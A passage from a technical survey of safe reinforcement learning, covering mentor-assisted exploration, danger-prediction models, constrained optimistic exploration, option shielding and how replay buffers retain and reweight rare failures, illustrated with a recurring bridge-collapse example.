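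The weights limit how many mistakes the agent makes, and the similarity check limits how dangerous each one can be. If n numbers describe a situation, the regret is at most of order T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of requests at most of order T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), leaving out constants and logarithms. For a million steps, these expressions give 0.01 and 100,000 requests when n = 1. When n = 10, they give 0.52 and about 720,000 requests, so the guarantee is weak. An agent may do better than its bound, but a robot's camera input has far more than ten dimensions.

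Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) extended the result from survival to reward in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. They proved that an agent that avoids catastrophe in this general sense also earns nearly as much reward as its mentor in tasks with irreversible actions and infinitely many states. The new bound on requests for help is of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). For T = 1,000,000, that gives about 32,000 requests when n = 1 and 530,000 when n = 10.

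If every trip in the bridge example looks the same, asking the mentor once can be enough. If the mentor recommends the detour, the agent can avoid the bridge without ever seeing it collapse. But if the mentor is too cautious and recommends the detour at r = 100, the agent learns the same mistake.

Other designs let the agent outperform its mentor. Cohen and colleagues built one called Mentee, which hands control to the mentor more often when it expects to learn more from doing so, and otherwise maximises its own expected reward. They tested it on a ten-by-ten grid where each cell had a 20% chance of containing a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Mentee deferred to the mentor on about 7% of steps. It earned more than the mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps.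 Mentee's exploration is safe only if the mentor is safe, and it can still make a fatal mistake when acting on its own predictions.

In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) add a guarantee for the agent's own actions. Their agent treats a very large negative reward as possible, although all true rewards lie between 0 and 1. Once it is used to good rewards, it sees little to gain and much to lose from trying anything new. When its predicted value falls to −1 or below, a mentor takes over. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent's own policy never causes a new kind of event before a mentor has, provided a short program can recognise that kind of event.

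The agent also hands over control at random to learn from its mentors. In the schedule used for the proof, these handovers become rarer but longer. With a discount factor of 0.99, this schedule alone puts mentors in control about 70% of the time around step one million and 26% around step one billion. If no mentor ever crosses the bridge, the safety guarantee keeps the agent off it at r = 100 too.

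### Telling the agent how close the danger is

The steps-to-cost model of Mani and colleagues needs no mentor, only a signal when a failure happens. It is a neural network that learns to predict how many steps away the next failure is. After each episode, the program labels every state with the number of actions the agent took between that state and the failure. If the episode contained no failure, every state gets the label H, the longest distance the model considers. For a state s with label δ, the training loss is

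−log Sδ(s)

where Sδ(s) is the probability that the model assigned to that label. The model therefore outputs a probability for each distance, with neighbouring distances grouped together to keep the list short. The agent receives this list as part of its observation.

The steps-to-cost model adds no penalty, so it doesn't change which policy is best. On the bridge, its best-fitting prediction is the observed frequency of collapses, about 0.001, whereas Lipton and colleagues' fear model gave the same state a score of 0.5. But until the first collapse, the steps-to-cost model has no data showing that the bridge is more dangerous than the detour.

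Mani and colleagues added the model to four existing algorithms: CPO, a multiplier with Stooke and colleagues' adjustments, Sauté, and CRPO, which alternates between raising reward and lowering cost. The table gives results with and without the model for three of the four tasks, averaged over five runs.

| Algorithm | Pen: return | Pen: drops in training | Driving: success | Driving: cost in training | Reaching a goal: return |
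|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 4,154 → 7,176 | 6,667 → 4,797 | 9% → 47% | 2,715 → 1,997 | 6.25 → 11.63 |
| Multiplier | 4,809 → 5,963 | 6,629 → 5,311 | 8% → 12% | 2,471 → 2,001 | 2.96 → 7.31 |
| Sauté | 3,831 → 4,094 | 9,100 → 6,316 | 8% → 15% | 10,170 → 8,682 | 3.63 → 4.46 |
| CRPO | 7,893 → 8,800 | 5,752 → 4,626 | 22% → 53% | 2,966 → 2,889 | 7.49 → 10.49 |

In the fourth task, a robot had to press buttons in the right order. The model improved both performance and safety in all 16 comparisons, although results varied widely between runs. For example, CPO's driving success with the model averaged 47%, with a spread of 34 percentage points around that mean. In the goal and button tasks, the model reduced the cost per step by only 2% to 7%.

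Higher returns with fewer failures suggest that the model reduces over-avoidance as well as violations. Mani and colleagues tested this more directly by varying how strictly the agents had to avoid failures. For a similar number of failures, agents with the model generally performed better. In the goal task, the relative gain was larger when CPO worked from colour images, where danger is harder to recognise. Adding the model raised CPO's return from 2.54 to 8.13 and lowered its cost rate from 2.0 to 1.7.

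Despite the safety gains, even the best agent dropped the pen 4,626 times in training. The model also predicts danger only a limited number of steps ahead, so it can rate the start of a long one-way road as safe even if the road leads to certain disaster. With algorithms such as CPO, the model's buffer discards data from old policies, so it may lose the record of a hazard the agent has learned to avoid.

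### Optimism about reward, caution about cost

An agent can also choose its risks more carefully. In optimistic exploration, the agent trains several value estimators, called critics, and treats their disagreement as a sign of its own uncertainty. It adds a multiple of this disagreement to the critics' average reward estimate, then shifts its action to increase the sum. This draws the agent to promising regions it hasn't explored much, though some may be dangerous.

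*Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026) adds a cost limit. Its method, COX-Q, first chooses the direction of the shift. If the expected cost is within the budget d, the agent follows only the optimistic reward estimate. Otherwise, it looks for a direction that lowers neither the estimated reward nor safety.

COX-Q then decides how far to go. Let η be the largest step allowed, Q_C the average cost estimate and s the rate at which that estimate rises along the chosen direction. If s is positive and the agent is within budget, the step is

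min(η, (d − Q_C)/s)

Suppose the budget is 10, the estimated cost is 8 and a full step would add 4. The agent then takes half a step. If it is over budget and the step would add any cost, it doesn't explore. The method also lowers the maximum step size when recent costs have exceeded the budget.

These limits only work if the cost estimates are right. The critics predict a range of possible outcomes rather than a single value. To avoid underestimating costs, COX-Q discards the lowest predictions or, in tasks where costs are rare, plans with a pessimistic estimate.

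In running tasks, the robots could exceed the speed limit often enough for the critics to learn from it. COX-Q kept the cost incurred during data collection near or below the budget of 5 per episode, especially later in training. In navigation tasks, where costs were rarer, the exploration rule made little difference. The critics underestimated costs early on and the agents exceeded the budget, although their costs later fell below it. Li and colleagues conclude that this underestimation is the main obstacle when costs are sparse.

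The same problem would be worse on the bridge. Before the first collapse, every critic has been trained only on zero costs, so they may all predict zero cost for crossing.

Li and colleagues also trained simulated cars to overtake, cross a junction and join a road at a T-junction. The next table adds up the results for the three scenarios. ORAC uses the same kind of critics as COX-Q and explores optimistically, but without a cost limit. CAL estimates costs cautiously and doesn't explore optimistically.

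| Method | Crashes and road departures in training | Collisions in 6,000 tests | Timeouts in 6,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAL | 3,958 | 245 | 19 |
| ORAC | 10,641 | 143 | 985 |
| COX-Q | 4,582 | 132 | 5 |

Compared with ORAC, COX-Q cut unsafe events in training by 57% and almost eliminated timeouts. Most of ORAC's timeouts came from overtaking, where the car ran out of time in 44% of tests. COX-Q therefore reduced over-avoidance as well as violations. Compared with CAL, COX-Q had 16% more unsafe events in training but 46% fewer collisions in tests. Part of the drop in collisions may come from COX-Q's critics, since CAL used simpler ones. Each method had only one training run per scenario, so small differences may be due to chance.

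### Shielding whole manoeuvres

If designers can describe the danger in advance, a shield can block risky actions before the agent takes them. A simple shield checks only the next action, which may be too late for a car that needs several steps to stop. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) applies the check to sequences of actions, called options, such as driving to the next intersection.

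The designers write rules that give the probability that a single action is safe. A safety critic then learns the probability that the whole option is safe. After an action a takes the car from state s to s′, the critic's target for option o is

P(safe | s, a) × [β + (1 − β) P(safe | s′, o)]

where β is the probability that the option ends in s′. If an option has three steps with safety probabilities of 1, 0.9 and 0.5, its overall safety is 0.45. A shield that looked only at the first step would rate it as perfectly safe.

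The shield multiplies the agent's probability of choosing each option by that option's estimated safety, then rescales the results so they add up to 1. If the agent would otherwise choose equally between two options with safety estimates of 0.9 and 0.1, with the shield it chooses the first 90% of the time.

Ascari and colleagues tested the method in a simulated city, where a car earned a reward of 1 for reaching its destination. On the larger map, it had to take a long detour around a military zone and, during school hours, around pedestrians. When the critic learned alongside the policy, cumulative violations were 87% lower than for an agent that chose options without any safety mechanism and 83% lower than for one with a multiplier, the only two baselines that also solved the task consistently.

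The multiplier agent had about 770 violations in the tuning runs with the selected settings, so an 83% reduction leaves roughly 130. Agents trained with six different fixed penalties between 0.1 and 1 all had about 140 violations, and none learned to reach the destination. The shielded agent therefore had about as many violations as agents that failed the task, which is good evidence that the shield prevents over-avoidance.

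On a smaller map, the car had a 0.3 probability at each step of being forced to repeat its last action. Both agents learned to reach the destination, but shielding whole options led to 75% fewer violations than shielding single actions. Training the critic in advance raised the reduction to 98%, and on the larger map it brought violations close to zero. But training it in advance requires earlier data on the options' outcomes, which may have to come from a simulator.

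The method also needs more prior knowledge than the steps-to-cost model or COX-Q. Ascari and colleagues assume that the safety rules are correct, the sensors make no errors and the options are already defined. Because the rules already classify hitting a pedestrian as dangerous, the critic only has to learn which manoeuvres lead to that collision.

Even with perfect rules, the shield would hardly affect how often the agent crosses the bridge. The bridge's safety is 0.999 and the detour's is 1, so an agent that would choose equally between them without the shield would still cross 49.975% of the time with it. This is harmless at r = 100, but at r = 1,000 the agent would still have to learn from the reward to avoid the bridge, because the shield accounts for how likely an accident is but not how bad it would be.

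If designers also know how the hazards move, the agent may not need to explore at all. In *Real-Time Motion Planning with Dynamic Hazards*, Iceland, Tuisov and colleagues (2026) simulated a robot that had to avoid rotating sprinklers. When the sprinklers turned at a constant, known speed, a classical search algorithm found a dry path in all 1,000 tests, while a trained PPO policy succeeded in 85%. When the speeds varied at random, the trained policy matched or slightly outperformed the best planner they tested and took shorter paths to the goal.

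### Changing the rules during training

A curriculum starts with an easier version of the task and gradually makes it harder. For safety, the designer can start with a loose limit on unsafe behavior and tighten it. HASARD reports a benefit from easier levels, but this only indirectly supports tightening a safety limit.

A schedule of budgets also limits the expected number of collapses to at most the sum of the budgets, provided the agent stays within its budget on every trip. Suppose the budget falls steadily from 0.001 collapses per trip to zero over 200,000 trips, and the agent uses all of it. On average, the bridge then collapses 100 times, the same as with a constant budget of 0.0005, but 75 of the collapses come in the first half of training, when the agent has most use for the information.

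Tightening the budget gradually can also reduce over-avoidance. Until the budget reaches zero, the multiplier can still fall, which can lead a cautious agent to return to the bridge. The designer therefore has to tighten the budget slowly enough for the agent to learn what it needs before the budget reaches zero, which is difficult without a rough idea of how rare the hazard is.

Starting with a strict budget and loosening it would prevent more accidents early on. This could help if the agent can learn about the danger from nearby safe states, but an agent that always takes the detour learns nothing about the bridge before the budget loosens.

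Li and colleagues compared COX-Q with PPOSimmer, a method that schedules risk during training, in tests on running robots. COX-Q learned from less data, but we can infer little about the schedule from this because COX-Q reuses old transitions and PPOSimmer does not.

Designers can phase in termination in a similar way, by ending the episode after only some violations at first. If an agent has a 1% chance of a violation at every step, giving each violation a 50% chance of ending the episode, instead of 100%, raises the share of episodes that reach step 100 from 37% to 61%. The agent can then learn more about the later parts of the task. Raising that chance as training goes on penalizes each violation more heavily, because the agent is more likely to lose the rewards it would have earned afterwards. But if those future rewards are negative, as in a task with a penalty at every step, ending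 the episode spares the agent further penalties, so it may learn to crash on purpose.

Phasing in termination doesn't reduce violations at the start, and it requires that the agent can continue after an accident, as it can in a simulator.

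## How can rare failures be kept in replay?

An agent will record few failures however carefully it explores, so it has to use them well. The designer of its replay buffer must decide which transitions to keep and which of those to draw for training. De Bruin, Kober and colleagues (2018) explain in *Experience Selection in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Control* that these decisions require different judgements. A good rule for drawing transitions picks those the agent can learn from now, while a good rule for keeping them has to anticipate what the agent will need later, because it can't recover a transition after deleting it.

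The bridge example shows why retention comes first. Suppose the buffer is a first-in, first-out queue of 10,000 transitions, and the agent prefers the detour and crosses the bridge on 2.5% of steps. The buffer then holds about 250 crossings, but only 0.25 collapses on average. About 78% of the time it contains no collapse, so no drawing rule can help. A robot that makes 50 decisions a second would replace the buffer's entire contents in 200 seconds.

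### Which transitions should the agent keep?

The most direct solution is to reserve part of the buffer for failures. This takes little space, because 100 of the 10,000 places could hold all the collapses from a typical 100,000 crossings. *Selective Experience Replay for Lifelong Learning* (2018) describes a more general design for agents that learn several tasks. It adds a long-term memory to the ordinary first-in, first-out buffer. Transitions in this memory are ranked by importance, and the lowest-ranked are deleted first. If the ranking ignores age, an old failure can outlast newer, less important transitions.

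Other retention rules do not require the agent to recognise failures. In reservoir sampling, once the buffer holds its maximum of C transitions, the agent stores its i-th transition with probability C/i, replacing a randomly chosen old one. Every transition so far is then equally likely to be in the buffer.

A second approach is to keep a wide range of situations in replay. *Improved Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotics Through Distribution-based Experience Retention* (de Bruin, Kober and colleagues, 2016) proposed a method that keeps the training distribution between the current policy's behaviour and an even spread over all states and actions. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition* (2023) describes the method's two buffers, one for recent transitions and one that stays close to the even spread. Working out how densely the stored transitions cover each region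 takes a lot of computation, so the method suits only small problems.

De Bruin and colleagues (2018) propose a criterion that takes less computation: keep the transitions where the agent deviated most from its policy in order to explore. They designed it for robots with continuous actions, but it also fits the bridge well. A cautious agent crosses only when it explores, so this rule would keep crossings and discard detours.

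The next table compares these rules for a buffer of 10,000 transitions. The agent crosses the bridge at every step for its first 100,000 steps, then prefers the detour until step one million.

| Retention rule | Collapses in the buffer, on average | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|
| First in, first out | 0.25 | 78% |
| Reservoir sampling | 1.2 | 29% |
| Half recent, half spread evenly over both routes | 2.6 | 7% |
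| Detours discarded before crossings | 10 | 0.005% |
| 100 places reserved for collapses | 100 | 0% |

Reservoir sampling helps only for a while. If the agent keeps taking the detour until step ten million, the average number of collapses in the buffer falls to 0.35, because its early crossings make up a shrinking share of its history. The first four rules preserve the true ratio of collapses to safe crossings, since none of them depends on how a crossing ended. Reserving space for collapses raises that ratio, so the agent has to correct for the extra collapses when it estimates the bridge's value.

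### What happens when the buffer loses variety

The evidence that buffer contents matter comes mainly from robot control. In an early study, *The importance of experience replay database composition in deep reinforcement learning*, de Bruin, Kober and colleagues (2015) examined a robot control problem in simulation and on real equipment. They found that training could fail when the stored transitions covered too narrow a range of states and actions. They emphasized the value of negative experiences far from the best policy, which an improving agent stops producing.

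The 2018 paper tested this on two simulated tasks. In one, a motor too weak to lift a pendulum directly has to swing it back and forth to get it upright, then balance it. In the other, four electromagnets move a steel ball to a set position on a track. The agents explored less as training went on, down to a tenth of the original level by episode 500. One agent kept only its last 10,000 transitions, or 50 episodes, and sampled them uniformly, while the other kept every transition and sampled surprising ones more often.

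On the pendulum, the agent that kept all its experience reliably found a near-optimal policy, while the agent with a small buffer got worse as exploration declined. In one run, the small-buffer agent could swing the pendulum up in either direction after 100 episodes. By episode 390, it had practised its preferred direction so much that it could no longer swing the pendulum up in the other. Its preferred direction then switched a few times quickly, and by episode 507 it could no longer balance the pendulum.

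On the ball task, however, the agent with the small buffer did significantly better. De Bruin and colleagues suggest that the magnets' force depends on the ball's position in such a complicated way that the value network must be very accurate in the states the agent visits. Fitting every past transition as well may reduce that accuracy. Even much larger networks trained on all the data did worse than small ones trained on recent data.

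These two agents differed both in which transitions they retained and in how they sampled them, so the researchers also varied the stored data directly. They kept the small buffer and uniform sampling but replaced a fraction of the transitions with artificial ones that had random states or random actions, computing the outcomes from the task's true physics. On the pendulum, the extra variety made learning much more stable, especially with small buffers. On the ball task, random states significantly reduced performance, while the right proportion of random actions helped slightly.

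The benefit of variety also depended on the algorithm. On the pendulum, variety helped an agent that learns a single value function over continuous actions, but seemed to hurt a deep Q-network with 15 discrete actions. *The Effects of Memory Replay in Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, 2017) finds a similar trade-off in a simplified mathematical model of Q-learning, in which too much or too little memory slows learning.

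These experiments suggest that a designer should keep a small, targeted store of failures instead of simply enlarging the buffer, because a large archive of ordinary transitions can make the agent less accurate in the states it visits most often. However, none of the experiments involved a rare catastrophe.

### Drawing surprising transitions more often

Once the buffer contains a failure, the agent still has to draw it. *Prioritized Experience Replay* proposes drawing transitions according to their temporal-difference error, which serves as a rough measure of how much the agent can still learn from them. The method has four steps:

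1. The agent gives each new transition the highest priority so far, so that it will probably replay the transition soon.
2. It draws transition i with probability P(i) = pᵢ^α / Σₖ pₖ^α, where pᵢ is the transition's priority and the sum covers the whole buffer.
3. It recalculates the temporal-difference error δᵢ of each transition it has drawn and updates its value estimates.
4. It sets the new priority to pᵢ = |δᵢ| + a small constant, which ensures that no transition's probability falls to zero.

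The exponent α sets how strongly a transition's priority affects its chance of being drawn. With α = 0, every transition is equally likely to be drawn, and with α = 1, the probability is proportional to the priority. The main experiments used α = 0.6, along with importance weights to offset the bias from uneven sampling.

Suppose a robot hits a wall and receives −1,000 where it had expected 0, while the other 9,999 transitions in its buffer each have an error of 1. Prioritized replay with α = 0.6 is 63 times as likely to draw the crash as any other given transition. In batches of 32, the crash then appears about once every five batches, compared with once every 312 under uniform sampling.

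With a step size of 0.1 and one update for every four actions, the robot replays the crash about 55 times before deleting it, compared with eight times under uniform drawing. The error falls to about 3, compared with 430 under uniform drawing. This calculation leaves out the importance weights, which would make each update smaller.

A second version ranks the transitions by error and sets the priority to 1/rank. This makes it less sensitive to extreme values, but it also ignores the size of the penalty. In a buffer of 10,000 transitions with α = 0.7, the one with the largest error gets about 2% of all draws, whether the penalty is 100 or a million. The two versions performed similarly on Atari games. "Prioritized Experience Replay" suggests that this may be because the agents clipped rewards and errors to between −1 and 1, which removed the extreme values.

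### The Blind Cliffwalk and other tests

The researchers first demonstrated the idea on the Blind Cliffwalk, a row of n states with two actions in each. The wrong action ends the episode with no reward, and the correct action moves the agent to the next state. The agent earns a reward of 1 only at the end of the row. The correct action alternates from state to state, so the agent can't apply what it learned in one state to the next.

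"Prioritized Experience Replay" fills the memory by playing out all 2ⁿ sequences of actions, only one of which succeeds. With n = 16, this gives 131,070 transitions, just one of which contains a reward. Sampling transitions according to their error takes far fewer updates to reach accurate value estimates than sampling uniformly. The number of updates varies by several orders of magnitude across sampling rules.

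The rare event in this test is a success among many failures, the reverse of the bridge example. Priority depends on the absolute size of the error, so a rare failure would get the same boost. But the success was in memory throughout, and training ended once the estimates were accurate. The test therefore can't show whether the method keeps a rare event in memory or prevents an agent from forgetting it later.

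A test on handwritten digits comes closer to the problem of rare failures. The researchers removed 99% of the training examples of the digits 0 to 4 and measured errors on a balanced test set. A network trained with prioritised drawing outperformed one trained with uniform drawing. Without being told which digits were rare, it did nearly as well as a network that gave them 100 times the usual weight. Collapses are rarer than these digits were, since only one crossing in 1,000 ends in a collapse, while each rare digit had one example for every 100 of a common digit.

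On 57 Atari games, prioritised replay raised the median score from 111% to 128% of the human level and roughly doubled the speed of learning. But Liu identifies conditions in which it harms learning.

*Prioritized Experience Replay* also discusses giving positive errors higher priority than negative ones, on the grounds that an outcome can be worse than expected in many ways but better in only one. Preliminary tests were inconclusive. This change would be risky for a safe agent, because an unexpected failure produces a negative error.

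### Why a failure loses its priority

Prioritising by error favours what the agent hasn't yet learned, so it protects poorly against forgetting what the agent has already learned. Suppose the robot keeps its crash in reserved space and replays it until the error is only 0.01, while the other transitions still have errors of 1. The crash is now drawn about once every 5,000 batches, compared with once every 312 batches under uniform drawing.

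The agent updates a transition's priority only when it draws that transition. If later training on other situations changes the network's estimate for the wall, the crash's priority stays at about 0.01, even if the true error has returned to 1,000. At one update for every four actions, the agent will take about 20,000 actions on average before it next draws the crash and updates its priority, and it may hit the wall again in the meantime.

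*Prioritized Experience Replay* suggests adding a staleness bonus, which raises a transition's priority the longer the agent goes without replaying it. This would guarantee that the agent occasionally replays old failures. The paper reports no results for the bonus.

Using prediction error to decide which transitions to keep is even riskier than using it to decide which to sample, which at least leaves failures in the buffer. De Bruin and colleagues point out that an agent that predicts a region well may delete its transitions from that region, and can't recover them if its predictions later deteriorate.

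The bridge behaves differently from the wall because its collapse is random. At r = 1,000, the correct value of crossing is −0.001. An agent with that estimate still has an error of about −1,000 for a collapse and about 1 for a safe crossing, since no single number can match both outcomes. The collapse therefore keeps its high priority as long as it stays in the buffer. This protects against forgetting, but the agent keeps replaying a transition from which it can learn nothing more.

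Large errors can come from randomness that no agent can predict. One alternative to prioritising by the size of the error is to prioritise by how much it has changed since the last replay. In tests, this didn't outperform prioritising by size, but the environments were nearly deterministic, so it had little opportunity to help.

### One priority for reward and cost

An agent with a cost critic has two temporal-difference errors for each transition, one for reward and one for cost. If only the reward error sets the priority, the agent may neglect a dangerous moment in which the reward was about what it expected. Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, combine the two errors in a single priority:

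p = ω_r|δ_r| + ω_c|δ_c|

Here δ_r is the reward error and δ_c the cost error. The weights depend on their ratio k = δ_r/δ_c, which the method limits to between 0.2 and 5:

ω_r = k/(1 + k) and ω_c = 1/(1 + k)

The larger error therefore gets the larger weight. If the reward error is 0.1 and the cost error is 10, k is 0.2, so the reward error gets a weight of 1/6 and the cost error gets 5/6. The priority is then 8.35, compared with 0.1 if it were based on the reward error alone.

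Li and Okhrin trained a simulated car on 1,300 scenarios recorded in real traffic. Its cost combined the probability of a collision with the likely harm, and was usually close to zero, with occasional spikes. The agent used a multiplier to stay within a cost limit. One version of the cost counted the risk to all road users, and the other counted only the risk to the car itself.

The researchers compared the full agent with an otherwise identical agent without prioritised replay. The table shows the average estimated risk to other road users in 75 new scenarios.

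| Cost limit | Everyone's risk counts: with priority | Everyone's risk counts: without | Only the car's risk counts: with priority | Only the car's risk counts: without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.071 | 0.165 | 0.099 | 0.154 |
| 0.75 | 0.088 | 0.139 | 0.157 | 0.128 |
| 1.0 | 0.099 | 0.134 | 0.119 | 0.176 |

Prioritised replay lowered both the risk to others and the risk to the car itself in five of the six comparisons. The exception for both was the agent that considered only its own risk at a limit of 0.75. At a limit of 1.0, when everyone's risk counted, only the full agent learned to satisfy the limit during training. The agent without prioritised replay received costs near zero on most steps and had difficulty learning from them.

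The differences are large but uncertain, because risk varied a lot within each set of results. At the strictest limit, for example, the average risk was 0.071, with a standard deviation of 0.074. The comparison also removed prioritisation entirely, and Li and Okhrin didn't test an agent that prioritised by reward error alone, so the improvement may have come from prioritised replay in general rather than from including the cost. The combined priority also fades like the ordinary one, because both errors shrink once the agent has fitted a failure.

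### Separate buffers for safe and unsafe transitions

A designer can guarantee that failures appear in training by storing them separately and drawing a fixed share of each batch from that store. The share stays the same even when the agent has fitted the stored failures well or new ones rarely arrive. *Prioritized Experience Replay* describes an early version for text-based games, which separated transitions with positive rewards from those with negative rewards and drew a set fraction from each group. Lipton and colleagues' danger buffer uses the same principle.

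*Look Before You Leap* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) uses separate buffers to train an agent that also learns a model of its environment. Before acting, the agent uses the model to predict the next few steps under its current policy. A network called the Blocker estimates the probability of a catastrophe during those steps. If the probability is too high, a planner chooses a different action.

The Blocker learns from a person who labels each transition as safe or unsafe. In the experiments, only contact with the obstacle counted as unsafe, so the person didn't have to judge whether a crash was coming. Each label took about 0.1 seconds, and the whole process took three to five hours, depending on the task. To collect enough failures, the researchers withheld the catastrophe penalty during this phase so the agent wouldn't quickly learn to avoid the obstacle. They also started some episodes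 close to the obstacle.

Half of each training batch comes from the unsafe buffer, which is 256 transitions in a batch of 512. If the buffer held only 25 failures, each would appear about ten times per batch, whereas uniform sampling from a million transitions would draw each one about once every 2,000 batches. Importance weights are used to compensate for this oversampling.

They tested the agent on five simulated tasks in which a puck, a robot arm or a four-legged robot had to avoid obstacles or boundaries. They compared it with STEVE, the underlying learning algorithm with no safety mechanism, and with a version of Saunders and colleagues' method, which learns from a person's interventions and blocks dangerous actions. STEVE kept causing catastrophes after its performance had levelled off. The version of Saunders and colleagues' method caused significantly fewer catastrophes than STEVE,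 but couldn't reliably prevent them in most of the tasks.

Xu and colleagues attribute this reduction to separate buffers, which they had added to that method as well. But the method also blocked actions and penalised the agent for attempting them, and STEVE did neither. To isolate the buffers' effect, the researchers would have needed an ablation, an experiment that removes one component and leaves everything else unchanged. They varied the prediction length, the penalty size and the planner, but not the buffers.

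Ju and colleagues train their receding-horizon safety critic on a larger share of failures, drawing 80% of each batch from the unsafe buffer and 20% from the safe one. These batches train only the critic, while the walking robot's policy learns from fresh data with PPO.

Ju and colleagues' unsafe buffer also holds the states up to H steps before each fall, and H = 25 worked best in their tests. The weight of each unsafe example shrinks by 5% for every step between the state and the fall, so a state 25 steps before a fall has a weight of 0.28.

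| Design | What the buffers train | What counts as unsafe | Unsafe share of each batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipton and colleagues | Fear model | The last k states before a catastrophe | 50% |
| Xu and colleagues | Policy, value estimates and model of the environment | Transitions labelled as catastrophes | 50% |
| Ju and colleagues | Safety critic | States within H steps of a fall | 80% |

Ju and colleagues' study also has no ablation that isolates the effect of the buffers. They compared their critic with SafeFall, an earlier method for predicting falls. In tests with pushes on flat ground, their critic classified 8% of unsafe episodes as safe, compared with 17% for SafeFall, and 7% of safe episodes as unsafe, compared with 2%. Training mostly on failures could produce this pattern of fewer missed dangers and more false alarms. But Ju and colleagues also combined several critics in a way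 that favoured the most pessimistic one, which would have the same effect, and the two methods labelled their data differently.

In the most direct test so far of replaying failures more often, Lipton and colleagues found that oversampling catastrophic states did not improve on the plain agent. They oversampled the catastrophes themselves, while Ju and colleagues' unsafe buffer also contains the states leading up to them. The negative result therefore doesn't rule out that the newer design helps, but this remains unproven.

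### When old failures become misleading

A permanent store of failures eventually fills with events from policies that the agent no longer follows. Q-learning can still use these events as long as the environment hasn't changed. For example, a stored bridge collapse records what happened when the agent crossed, whichever policy it was following. But if engineers have since repaired the bridge, the old collapses will keep the agent away from a route that is now safe.

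De Bruin and colleagues tested the effect of age by keeping some of the artificial transitions in the buffer much longer than others. Age made no difference on the ball task. On the pendulum, old transitions did harm only when they contained random actions in states that an earlier policy had visited. This suggests that age alone is a minor problem, but the physics of both tasks never changed, so the old transitions were still accurate.

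Labels that depend on what the agent did next are more likely to go out of date. Ju and colleagues' critic is trained on whether a robot fell within the next H steps, which depends partly on how well the robot could recover at the time. Suppose an early policy fell after 60% of stumbles and the current one falls after 5%. If the buffers contain 1,000 stumbles from each, 650 of the 2,000 ended in a fall. That is 32.5%, more than six times the current rate, even before the critic draws 80% of its batches from the unsafe buffer. A critic trained on these data would tend to intervene when the robot could have recovered by itself.

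Deleting old failures would remove outdated labels, but also the protection against forgetting. Gao and colleagues' cost memory lacks this protection because it holds only unsafe states that the previous round's policy collected. *Prioritized Experience Replay* suggests recording each transition's age and using it to keep enough old experience to stop the agent from repeating earlier mistakes. With a simulator, a designer could also restart the current policy from the stored states and replace each old label with the new outcome.

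## What does replaying failures more often do to the learned policy?

Replaying failures more often can change what an agent learns, as well as how quickly it learns. Suppose r = 100, so the agent should cross the bridge, and half of the crossings it replays are collapses. Without a correction, the value estimate settles around the average reward in the replayed transitions:

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−100) = −49.5

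Crossing the bridge is actually worth 0.899, but the agent values it at −49.5 and so takes the detour, which is worth 0.8. More training doesn't help, since −49.5 is the right value for a bridge that collapses half the time. Much milder oversampling also causes the mistake. The agent switches to the detour once collapses make up more than 0.198% of the crossings it replays, about twice their natural share.

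### Correcting with importance weights

The standard correction multiplies each temporal-difference error by an importance weight, the true probability of the sample divided by the probability with which the agent drew it. The weight is 0.001/0.5 = 0.002 for a collapse and 0.999/0.5 = 1.998 for a safe crossing. The weighted average is then

0.5 × 1.998 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.002 × (−100) = 0.899

The correction keeps one benefit of oversampling, which is lower variance in the updates. When the estimate is 0.899, a safe crossing has a weighted error of 0.202 and a collapse has one of −0.202, so the estimate moves up and down in equal steps. Under uniform replay, the errors would be 0.101 and −100.9, and their variance would be about 250 times larger. *An Equivalence between Loss Functions and Non-Uniform Sampling in Experience Replay* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2020) proves that, among schemes with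 the same average update, one with equal-sized steps has the lowest variance.

The agent needs the true frequencies to calculate the weights. If it keeps collapses in reserved space, the buffer no longer reflects how common they are, so the agent has to keep a separate count of all its crossings and collapses. The weights remove the error that replay adds, but the count can still be misleading when there have been too few crossings. If the bridge happens to collapse twice in the first 1,000 crossings, the corrected estimate is 0.798, and the agent takes the detour.

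*Prioritized Experience Replay* uses the weight

w = (1 / (N × P))^β

where N is the number of transitions in the buffer and P is the probability of drawing this one. With β = 1 the correction is complete, and with β = 0 there is none. In the main experiments with error-based priorities, β rose steadily from 0.4 to 1 over training. The reasoning was that a small bias matters little while the policy and the targets are still changing. In tests on a few Atari games, full correction made early learning slower than no correction, but it reduced the risk of settling on a poor policy too soon. *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same weights, with β also rising to 1, for training language models.

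Partial correction is riskier when one outcome is extreme. Fujimoto and colleagues show that prioritised replay with squared errors has the same average update as uniform replay with a different loss, |δ|^(2 + α − αβ), where δ is the temporal-difference error, α is the strength of prioritisation and β is the strength of the correction. With an exponent of 2, the learned estimate is the mean, and a higher exponent gives outliers more influence. The estimates below are for the bridge with r = 100, α = 0.6 and up-to-date priorities.

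| β | Exponent | Estimated value of the bridge | Preferred route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.6 | −0.33 | Detour |
| 0.4 | 2.36 | 0.37 | Detour |
| 0.8 | 2.12 | 0.79 | Detour |
| 1 | 2 | 0.899 | Bridge |

The agent prefers the bridge only when β is above about 0.82. If β rises steadily from 0.4 to 1, it reaches that value 70% of the way through training, and until then the agent crosses only to explore.

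### Which changes to replay bias the answer?

An agent can replay crossings ten times as often as detours without biasing a table of values, as long as one in 1,000 of the replayed crossings is still a collapse. The agent updates its estimate for the bridge more often, but the estimate still averages 0.899. Replay biases the estimate when it changes the mix of outcomes for the same state and action.

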